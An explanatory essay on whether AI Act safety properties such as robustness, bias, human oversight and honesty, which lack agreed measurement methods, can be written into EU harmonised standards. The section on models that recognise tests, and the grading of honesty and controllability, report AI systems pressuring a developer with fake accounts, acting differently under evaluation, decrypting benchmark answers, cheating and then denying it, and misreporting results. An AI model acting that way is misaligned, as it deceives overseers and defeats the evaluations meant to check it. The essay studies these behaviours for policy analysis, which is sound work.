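# Whether safety properties without agreed measurement methods can enter harmonised technical standards

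## Harmonised standards and the AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body drafts at the request of the European Commission to support an EU law. If a company builds its product to such a standard, the authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU has regulated machinery, toys, lifts and many other products in this way since the 1980s. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies the same method to high-risk AI systems.

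Harmonised standards suit properties that can be tested. Under the drafting rules, an assessor must be able to check whether each requirement has been met. The AI Act, however, requires robustness, effective human oversight and the protection of fundamental rights, and specialists have no agreed test for much of this. It is an open question whether such properties can enter a harmonised standard and, if so, in what form.

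### From essential requirement to presumption of conformity

In 1985, a reform called the New Approach confined EU legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, according to a February 2026 reply from the European Commission to the European Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about EU institutions). An essential requirement is a result that the law requires in general terms, without prescribing how to reach it. For example, EU toy law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. Under the matching standard, a loose part fails if it fits entirely inside a cylinder of fixed dimensions.

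The Commission first issues a standardisation request, a formal decision asking one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to draft given standards. These bodies, which are private organisations, write the text. The Commission then assesses the result against the law and its own request. If the assessment is favourable, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU. Until this last step, called citation, a standard gives no presumption of conformity, even if the standards bodies have approved it and put it on sale.

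Once a standard has been cited, a product that complies with it enjoys a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's FAQ on the AI standards says this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the product has to disprove its conformity. The presumption is therefore rebuttable, and the legal duty does not change. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, notes that following a standard is usually optional, while following the AI Act is mandatory. A company may ignore the standard and show by other means that it meets the law, but the burden of proof is then on the company.

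An annex to the standard, known as Annex Z, determines how far the presumption reaches. It maps the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover and records what they leave uncovered. If a law has requirements A, B and C, and the annex lists clauses for A and part of B, a company that follows every clause has the presumption only for A and that part of B. A standard can therefore be valid without covering a property that the law requires. Recital 4 of the European Commission's standardisation request for high-risk AI, decision C(2025) 3871 of June 2025, sets the same limit by tying the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

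The Commission has limited power over the text of a harmonised standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final drafts, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the James Elliott Construction case of 2016. It added that it may not interfere with the technical substance, provided that the standard follows the required procedure and matches the law. So the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that lacks a usable test for some property, but it cannot write the test into the standard itself. It may also adopt its own common specifications, which are a separate instrument. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

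### What the AI Act demands of high-risk systems

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. One consists of systems for use in eight sensitive fields listed in its Annex III, among them employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other consists of AI that is itself a product under older EU safety law, or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device. For both groups, the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) has to meet these requirements:

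- Article 9: a risk management system covering health, safety and fundamental rights
- Article 10: the governance and quality of data, including the examination of data for bias
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic logging of events
- Article 13: transparency and instructions for those who use the system
- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system effectively
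- Article 15: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures to ensure that it complies with the Act.

The standardisation request asks for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure, under Article 43, for establishing that a system meets the requirements). Recital 4 of the request connects the presumption of conformity only with Articles 9 to 15, but the Commission also asked for a standard on quality management, which Article 17 covers, and has considered candidate standards for a presumption under that article. In practice, the Commission treats Article 17 as part of the mechanism.

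### Who drafts and who votes

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts join through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and draft the standards in working groups. Seven Commission officials follow the work as non-voting observers, who explain the Act and comment on drafts but do not write them.

A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which the 34 national members vote and interested parties may comment. Normally the members then hold a formal vote on the revised text, and ratification follows. Trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses each have an EU-funded organisation that takes part and may give an opinion but cannot vote. One of these organisations, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said in slides for a January 2026 event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026) that the right to give an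 opinion is nice to have but has "limited teeth". ETUC also pointed out that voting runs through the national bodies and that it does not have 34 experts, one for each.

The makeup of the working groups is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The European Commission replied by citing a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute because the committee's working documents are confidential and its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She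 judged that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

The Commission did a trial run of that review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials checked all the drafts against a checklist that includes reproducible tests and objectively verifiable compliance. They found problems with the standards' scope, how the standards fitted together and how detailed the technical requirements were.

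### The attempt to speed up the drafting

By the autumn of 2025 the work was badly late. On 14–16 October, the governing technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. JTC 21 was to form a small drafting group of its active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the members would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

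Several committee members objected. CMS reported their warnings that having fewer drafters and fewer steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus" and could have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC answered that the enquiry stays open to everyone. It does, but this does not fully answer the objection, because under the accelerated route a standard may be published with a test unchanged even after an expert shows during the enquiry that the test does not work. If the Commission cites that standard, it confers a presumption of conformity until it is revised.

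CMS also noted that consensus was proving hardest to reach on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Agreed tests are scarce in these areas, but the evidence is too weak to show that this caused the delay. Committees also fall behind because members disagree about cost or scope, or because volunteers run out of time, and CMS did not separate these causes.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission has cited one standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems under Article 17. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*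 describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The standard addresses the provider's organisation and does not specify how an AI system must perform.

The other standards are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. The table matches them by title to the ten areas of the request and gives the latest stage on public record for each. The titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet on Luxembourg's official quality portal. The dates for risk management and cybersecurity come from two iTeh Standards catalogue entries, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*.

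| Area of the request | Article | Document | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 (bias) | Under development, July 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, July 2026 |
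| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) | Under development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | No title on the Luxembourg list | – |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 |

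The lack of a robustness entry in Portail Qualité's list does not show that nobody is drafting a text on the subject, because the list covers only the committee's major projects. The two forecasts are firmer evidence on timing, and both fall after the target of late 2026. National comment periods on the risk management draft have differed. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), took comments from 10 May to 9 July. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a comment period of 11 September to 11 November for a bilingual edition. The later dates are presumably due to the translation, since DIN had issued the English text in June.

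JTC 21 is also working on documents that will not give a presumption of conformity. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one of them, a technical report on how the standards fit together, as purely informative.

Meanwhile, EU legislators have postponed the deadline. The Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) followed on 8 July 2026. Its second recital lists the "delayed preparation of standards" and late preparations by national authorities among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for the systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products under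 older safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement gives the committee more time but does not change what Articles 9 to 15 require, and the extra time will help only if the missing tests can be developed in a year or two.

Companies that want an interim standard often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Independent bodies can audit and certify companies against it. However, it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and the Commission has judged it unsuitable for meeting Article 17.

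### The argument in four steps

If a property that the Act requires cannot enter a harmonised standard, the requirement still applies. The provider has no presumption of conformity for that property and must convince the authorities by other means, while the authorities have no common criteria for judging its case.

1. A harmonised standard may contain only verifiable requirements, that is, requirements whose fulfilment an independent assessor can check objectively.
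2. Verifying a requirement takes an agreed measurement method: a defined quantity, and a test procedure that specialists accept as valid and that gives consistent results in different laboratories.
3. Some of the safety properties that the AI Act demands have no agreed measurement method.
4. Therefore those properties cannot enter a harmonised standard.

The first three steps are premises for the fourth, and premise 2 looks like the weakest. It is plausible for outcome requirements, which set how the product must perform, such as a maximum error rate, but much less plausible for process requirements, which set what the provider must do. An auditor can check that a provider tested its system for robustness, recorded the results and had a named person review them, even if there is no agreed way to measure robustness. This leaves open whether the property itself has entered the standard or only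 its name.

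## What counts as an agreed measurement method

Premise 3 holds that some of the safety properties in the AI Act have no agreed measurement method. Whether this is true depends on what people mean by "we can measure it", because the phrase can refer to any of four agreements:

- Specialists agree on what the property is.
- They agree that a given procedure captures this property and not a different one (validity).
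- Different laboratories that apply the procedure to the same item get nearly the same result (reproducibility).
- Specialists agree on a threshold, the level that separates acceptable from unacceptable.

The small-parts test for toys has all four. It is clear what it means for a part to be small enough to swallow or inhale. The test cylinder roughly imitates a young child's throat. Two laboratories using the same cylinder will rarely disagree about a part, and the cylinder's dimensions set the threshold.

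Other measurements have only some of these properties. A word count of an instruction manual is reproducible, but it is useless as a measure of how well users understand the product. European countries agree on how to measure blood alcohol but set different limits for drivers.

Premise 2 requires all of the four agreements except the one on a threshold. If only the threshold is missing, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and more laboratory work will not settle that question. Premise 3 is therefore false for any property that lacks only an agreed threshold.

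### How laboratories show that their results agree

The usual way to check reproducibility comes from ISO 5725, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, distinguishes trueness from precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value. Precision is how close the results are to one another. A property such as robustness has no accepted reference value, so for now laboratories could check only the precision of a robustness test.

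To do so, several laboratories measure identical items by the same written procedure. Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies*, a guide for chemists, asks for at least eight laboratories and normally at least five materials. Under the ISO model, each result is the sum of a general mean, a bias peculiar to the laboratory, and a random error. The bias stays the same whenever that laboratory measures, while the error changes from run to run. Since the two are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

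reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

The square root of this sum is the reproducibility standard deviation. If two laboratories measure the same item, their results should differ by less than about 2.8 of these standard deviations in 95% of cases. The factor is 1.96 × √2, because 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result.

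In an invented example, a robustness test gives scores from 0 to 100. When one laboratory repeats the test on the same system, its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Between laboratories the standard deviation is 4 points, perhaps because each laboratory picks its own corrupted images. The reproducibility variance is therefore 1² + 4² = 17, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 points and a reproducibility limit of about 11.5 points. If one laboratory gives system A 85 and another gives system B 92, the 7-point gap is well inside the limit, so the scores do not show that B is more robust. With a pass mark of 90, A would fail and B would pass, possibly only because different laboratories tested them.

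Averaging a hundred runs in each laboratory would almost eliminate the random error, but the limit would fall only to 11.2 points because the laboratories' biases would remain. If one laboratory tested both systems, its bias would affect both scores equally, so the limit would be 2.8 points and a gap of 7 would be a real difference. But a harmonised standard has to work for many providers and assessors who do not share a laboratory. They need a tighter procedure, for example one that fixes the set of corrupted images.

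AI systems fit this model imperfectly. The ISO method covers only single values on a continuous scale, and it assumes that laboratories measure the identical item in exactly the same way. A score calculated from a thousand test inputs is such a value, but an assessor's verdict that human oversight is "effective" is not. The assumption of an identical item is also difficult to meet. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that providers update their models often. A laboratory can suppress the randomness by fixing software versions and random seeds, but the test conditions then often differ from those in real use. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, and having laboratories report how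 much their results vary across runs and hardware. Chemists already expect a known spread of readings rather than identical ones, so randomness alone does not make AI systems impossible to measure.

Something close to an interlaboratory comparison exists for AI benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compares its rankings of models with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.74 (where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). On four others, which score free-text answers by exact match, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the newer study's did not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so both figures are rough. Even so, the four benchmarks illustrate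 how a detail of the prompt can shift results, much as a laboratory's bias can.

### Whether the tests capture the property

Results that agree are of little use if the test doesn't measure the property it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of benchmarks for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) had dealt with this problem. Keyword searches and screening narrowed 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed these against a common questionnaire.

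The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmark measures, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that specialists widely share. Alignment benchmarks, which cover properties such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the 46 articles that were assessed by two reviewers, agreement between the reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the general picture would hold even if they were off by a good deal.

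Bean and colleagues mostly recorded what benchmark makers had written, while Desai and colleagues tested the benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning did, but the correlations between benchmarks for safety properties such as bias and refusal (declining harmful requests) were often weak, and some were close to zero or negative.

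BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how this can happen. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. This accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. A company could therefore improve its bias result by making the model better at reasoning.

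Whether two benchmarks used the same scoring format predicted their agreement better than whether they addressed the same property. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations do not prove the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. In that case, specialists would lack a shared definition rather than a valid test, which is hardly better for a standard.

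### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a chemical sample, an advanced AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Its score then measures how it behaves under test, but the regulator wants to know how it behaves in use.

During an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. AISI investigated and published its findings on 23 October 2026. Newer models attacked less often, but their outputs also referred more often to being in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate would fall in either case, so it cannot show whether the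 newer models are safer in real use or only behave better when they recognise a test.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) tried to isolate the effect of awareness in a small experiment. Two Anthropic models received a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single artificial task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large and only one sentence of the prompt had changed.

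Developers do not yet correct their results for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust the score without one.

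Test awareness can distort capability tests too. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model searches well.

An interlaboratory study would not catch this, because eight laboratories could run the same procedure on the same model and all get the same misleadingly good score if the model recognised the test each time. The problem is limited to models that can recognise tests. Many high-risk systems, such as programs that sort chest X-rays, are simpler and have no comparable way to tell a test from ordinary work.

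### Robustness under Article 15

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness roughly means that a system keeps working when conditions are not ideal. The same article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities, and *Recital 74* of the Act repeats this instruction. The legislators evidently knew that the methods for measuring what they required were not ready.

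Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed Article 15 of the Act from a legal and technical perspective. The Act does not define robustness. One paragraph of the article requires an "appropriate" level of it, while another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. These wordings can lead to different results. Suppose faulty inputs make a system fail in 2% of cases, which is tolerable for its purpose, and the provider could halve the rate at great expense. The provider may leave the rate at 2% if robustness need only be "appropriate", but arguably must reduce it if the system has to be "as resilient as possible".

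Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act regulates AI systems, whereas most technical research on robustness deals with models. A model is only one component of a system. If a system detects blurred images and passes them to a human, it may cope well with blur even though its model does not. A test of the model alone would then understate the system's robustness.

There is also no single robustness score, because the result depends on which measure of accuracy the tester uses. Imagine a system that screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. On clear images it detects 90 of the ill patients and raises 90 false alarms, so it classifies 900 patients correctly, or 90%. On blurred images it detects only 60 of the ill patients but raises just 45 false alarms, so it classifies 915 correctly, or 91.5%. Any laboratory could correctly calculate and reproduce both results, but blur causes no loss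 in overall accuracy while reducing the share of ill patients detected by a third.

Finally, Nolte and colleagues point to the requirement for "consistent" performance over the lifecycle, which has no established measure. A tester would need to know how much performance can vary and still count as consistent, and over what period.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that these difficulties follow from the nature of robustness. According to the paper, a tester has to specify the robustness *of* what (which aspect of performance must stay stable) and the robustness *to* what (which disturbances the system must withstand). The paper compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the system with deliberately manipulated images, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the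 tuberculosis study, researchers trained the system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups measured how well the system separated ill from healthy patients before and after the disturbance, but a good result in one test would be almost no evidence of a good result in the other. The Act also deals with deliberately manipulated inputs under cybersecurity, so the kidney test may not count as a robustness test in the legal sense.

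International standards have not supplied an agreed method for measuring robustness. Tamponi and colleagues describe the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks as it stood in 2025. The first part surveys ways to assess robustness, the second covers mathematical proofs, and a third, on manipulated inputs and changes in the data, was still being planned. The first part defines robustness as maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances, which no finite test can establish.

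Specialists thus lack a shared definition of robustness in general, and without one, nobody can validate a procedure for measuring it. Much of the difficulty disappears, however, once a tester names the performance measure and the disturbance. The tuberculosis test is clear enough for another laboratory with the same data to repeat, and it would be quite feasible to run an interlaboratory study to check whether the results agree closely enough.

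### Grading the other properties

The table grades each property on the three agreements that make up a measurement method. It leaves out thresholds because none of these properties has one that applies to AI in general. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The grades are judgements, and those for explainability and human oversight are the least certain.

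| Property | Shared definition | Valid procedure | Results agree across laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in classification | Yes | Yes, with representative data | Likely, with the same data |
| Robustness in general | No | No | No |
| Robustness to one named disturbance | Yes | Often | Plausible, but needs a study |
| Bias | Several rival ones | Disputed | Likely for a fixed formula |
| Explainability | No | No | Unknown |
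| Effectiveness of human oversight | Partly | No | Doubtful |
| Risk to fundamental rights | No | No | No |
| Honesty (advanced models) | Partly | Weakened by test awareness | Unknown |
| Controllability (advanced models) | Partly | Weakened by test awareness | Unknown |

Accuracy comes closest to having an agreed measurement method. If a system sorts items into categories, a tester can compare its answers with the correct ones and count how many match. The online guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists a 2022 ISO/IEC specification that gives an overview of the statistical measures for such tasks. The tester still has to choose among these measures, as the screening example shows, but each has an exact definition. Accuracy is harder to measure for systems that write text, since a question may have many good answers.

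Bias has exact formulas too, but they conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A system that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors about either group, but it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The system is free of bias if bias is measured by comparing error rates, and heavily biased if it is measured by comparing selection rates. Laboratories would get the same result for each measure, but they don't agree on which measure represents bias. That choice depends partly on whether one thinks an employer should make up for earlier disadvantages.

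Explainability can also mean two things, that an explanation is faithful to what the system computed or that it helps a person judge the output. A long list of calculations can be faithful without helping anyone. Bisconti and Galisai add that, for many AI systems, nobody can explain the inner mechanism in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety.

Human oversight could plausibly be measured as the share of the system's mistakes that the overseer notices and corrects. A laboratory could plant mistakes and count how many the overseers catch. But the result would depend on who the overseers were, how tired they were and how often mistakes occurred. People who expect planted mistakes may also be more alert than on an ordinary working day, which makes the test's validity doubtful. In the ISO model, the between-laboratory variance would include all the differences between groups of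 staff, and it could easily be too large for the score to be useful.

Risk to fundamental rights is the furthest from measurement. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Probability is hard to estimate for new systems with little history. Severity is even harder to measure, because there is no common unit for comparing a loss of privacy with an unfair refusal of benefits. Disagreements about that comparison are about values, so an experiment would not settle them.

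Honesty and controllability matter mainly for the most advanced models, which fall partly under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Some tests exist, such as the AISI test reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most did not admit it when asked. This is good evidence of dishonesty in those tasks, because the testers could compare each model's answer with what it had done. A test that found no dishonesty would be weaker evidence of honesty. For example, in peralice's trials, Fable 5.2 at first seemed so honest that peralice suspected the automatic graders were raising false alarms, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

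On controllability, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models follow the goals their operators intend. It found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models frequently refused the tasks. It is unclear how to score a refusal, because the operator did not get what was intended, yet a model that declines openly is easier to control than one that pretends to comply. Test awareness adds to the uncertainty, since a model that recognises the test could behave well only during the test.

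### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 holds for fewer properties than the Act's wording suggests. It is false for classification accuracy, where a measurement method exists and only the threshold is missing. It barely holds for robustness to a named disturbance, which is clearly defined and often has test procedures, but laboratories have not yet shown that their results agree. The same is largely true of bias once someone has chosen a formula.

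There is no agreed method for measuring robustness or bias as the Act names them, without further specification. The same is true of explainability, the effectiveness of human oversight, risk to fundamental rights, and honesty and controllability in advanced models. Agreement is more achievable for some of these properties than for others. A drafting committee could do much for robustness by listing disturbances for each type of use, which is laborious but mostly requires writing and testing. Measuring the effectiveness of human oversight requires experiments with real staff in realistic conditions. Measuring honesty and controllability requires a way to show that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. Further research may never produce an agreed quantity for risk to fundamental rights.

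If a committee obtains a method by narrowing the property, the standard also covers less. For example, a test for blurred images would let a provider claim that its screening system is robust to blur, but the committee would have to record in Annex Z that the standard does not cover other disturbances.

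## What it means for a requirement to be verifiable

The drafting rules for harmonised standards are adapted from international ones. *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*, a self-assessment form for the European standards bodies, tells CEN and CENELEC to follow Part 3 of their Internal Regulations. Part 3 is a modified version of the 2021 ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, the two main international standards bodies' rules for writing standards. Both appear to be current. CEN's *Reference documents* dates the latest Part 3 to 2022, and slides by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) quote a 2026 ISO/IEC procedure that still refers to the 2021 Directives.

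### What the rule bars

ISO/IEC (2021) define a requirement as an expression of "objectively verifiable criteria" that a user must fulfil, without deviation, to claim conformance. A separate clause on verifiability allows a standard to include only requirements that can be verified. "Objectively" most naturally means that two competent assessors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict.

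The current edition keeps two prohibitions from older editions. Drafters may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength", because these are subjective. They also may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee does not replace such a test.

Because of the ban on subjective phrases, a committee cannot simply copy the AI Act's wording into a standard. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, which is the same kind of phrase as "adequate strength". The European Commission's *Vademecum on European standardisation in support of Union legislation and policies* (2015), which the standards bodies have agreed to follow, gives another reason not to copy the law. A harmonised standard should specify means of meeting the law, and repeating the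 law "does not provide means".

The restriction on stability and lifetime affects the Act's requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If a draft said that a system's error rate may not rise by more than one percentage point in five years, the committee would need a quick test that predicts five years of use. Makers of electronic parts can often speed up ageing with heat, but there is no comparable way to speed up the changes in patients, equipment and working habits that make an AI system less accurate. For these properties, the Directives nearly state premise 2, that there can be no requirement without a test. But the restriction applies only to claims about the product, so a standard could still require the provider to check the error rate every month and act if it rises.

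Premise 1, that a harmonised standard may contain only verifiable requirements, needs a small qualification, because standards also contain recommendations, which use "should" instead of "shall" and are not mandatory. A property without a test can appear in a recommendation or an informative annex. But the Vademecum says that provisions in an informative annex cannot be linked to essential requirements, so such a mention has no legal effect. Premise 1 therefore holds for the purposes of the presumption of conformity.

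### Outcome and process requirements

ISO/IEC prefer requirements on the product's performance (outcome requirements) to requirements on the provider's conduct (process requirements). In their example, a standard for a table should set stability and strength tests rather than demand four wooden legs. For the same reason, drafters should usually leave out manufacturing requirements and rely on tests of the finished product.

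ISO/IEC make an exception for some fields, such as pressure vessels, where they accept that the manufacturing process must be inspected. One reason is presumably that nobody can measure a particular vessel's bursting pressure without destroying it. Similar reasoning supports process requirements for AI, since a test of the finished system may miss important properties.

An assessor can also verify a requirement without measuring anything. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* lists inspection, examination and auditing alongside testing as ways to demonstrate conformity.

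EU practice has still tended to discourage process requirements. A drafters' guide called *Checklist* warns against replacing product requirements with requirements on a company's competence or resources. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), which sets out how officials decide on citation, says that standards should not contain requirements for management systems unless the standardisation request calls for them. How much room JTC 21 has to include such requirements therefore depends on the wording of the request.

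### What Annex II of the request allows

Annex II of the European Commission's standardisation request sets the conditions for the AI standards. Three of its phrases bear on verifiability.

Under the annex, specifications are to be "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". The annex does not define these terms, but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear. A technology-based specification might require a stop button, a process-based one a review before each release, and a methodology-based one a particular way of drawing test samples. Because of the "or", a standard does not need all three. It can still include outcome requirements, since the annex refers to specifications "of safety and performance requirements" and a recital describes harmonised standards as "performance-based". But a committee that cannot write an outcome requirement may write a process requirement instead.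 The specifications must be detailed enough to ensure compliance with the Act, which excludes a process so loose that a provider could follow it and ignore the problem.

The standards must include test procedures, objectively verifiable criteria and methods for assessing compliance "where applicable". This phrase is more convincingly read as letting a committee leave out verifiable criteria only where they would make no sense, such as in a list of definitions, than as letting it leave them out whenever it has none. The ISO/IEC rule has no "where applicable" exception, and the Commission's 2016 procedure treats a breach of the drafting rules as a defect. The phrase can therefore excuse a missing laboratory test, but not a requirement that no assessor could check.

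The same sentence refers to compliance "with such specifications", not with the Act. The assessor checks whether the provider has met the clause. The Commission separately considers whether the clause is good enough for the Act before it cites the standard.

Finally, the standards must take account of the state of the art. Annex II defines this as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and accepted by practitioners as good practice. It does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". The usual statistical measures of classification accuracy qualify, but a new method of correcting scores for a model's awareness of being tested would not, so a committee could omit it and still meet this requirement. The committee could also choose to adopt such a method, because "not necessarily" does not exclude experimental research.

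This definition protects providers from tests that may turn out to be worthless. But products can reach the market before the methods for testing them have matured, and the standard must then rely on older tests or process requirements for a modern system. Article 8 of the Act makes a similar allowance by applying the essential requirements in the light of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

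### What the Joint Research Centre expected

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, calls for standards with clear, prescriptive and verifiable requirements. The brief gives its seven authors' views, not an official position. It notes that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. It also calls for standards that address the AI system and its risks to individuals. According to the brief, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI.

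The brief accepted that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds, or a way of measuring robustness, for every system. It expected standards to tell providers how to choose and justify their own metrics, thresholds and methods. The table compares this position with the Commission's request, issued the following year.

| Area | JRC brief, 2024 | Request, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
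| Accuracy | Requirements that make providers show their metrics and thresholds to be appropriate and effective | Providers must select, declare and reliably measure metrics and levels; the standards add metrics for certain systems "where justified" |
| Robustness | Criteria for choosing measures; conditions for testing | Cover all elements of Article 15(4) |
| Human oversight | Verifiable outcomes; criteria for testing effectiveness, with people where needed | Cover all elements of Article 14 |

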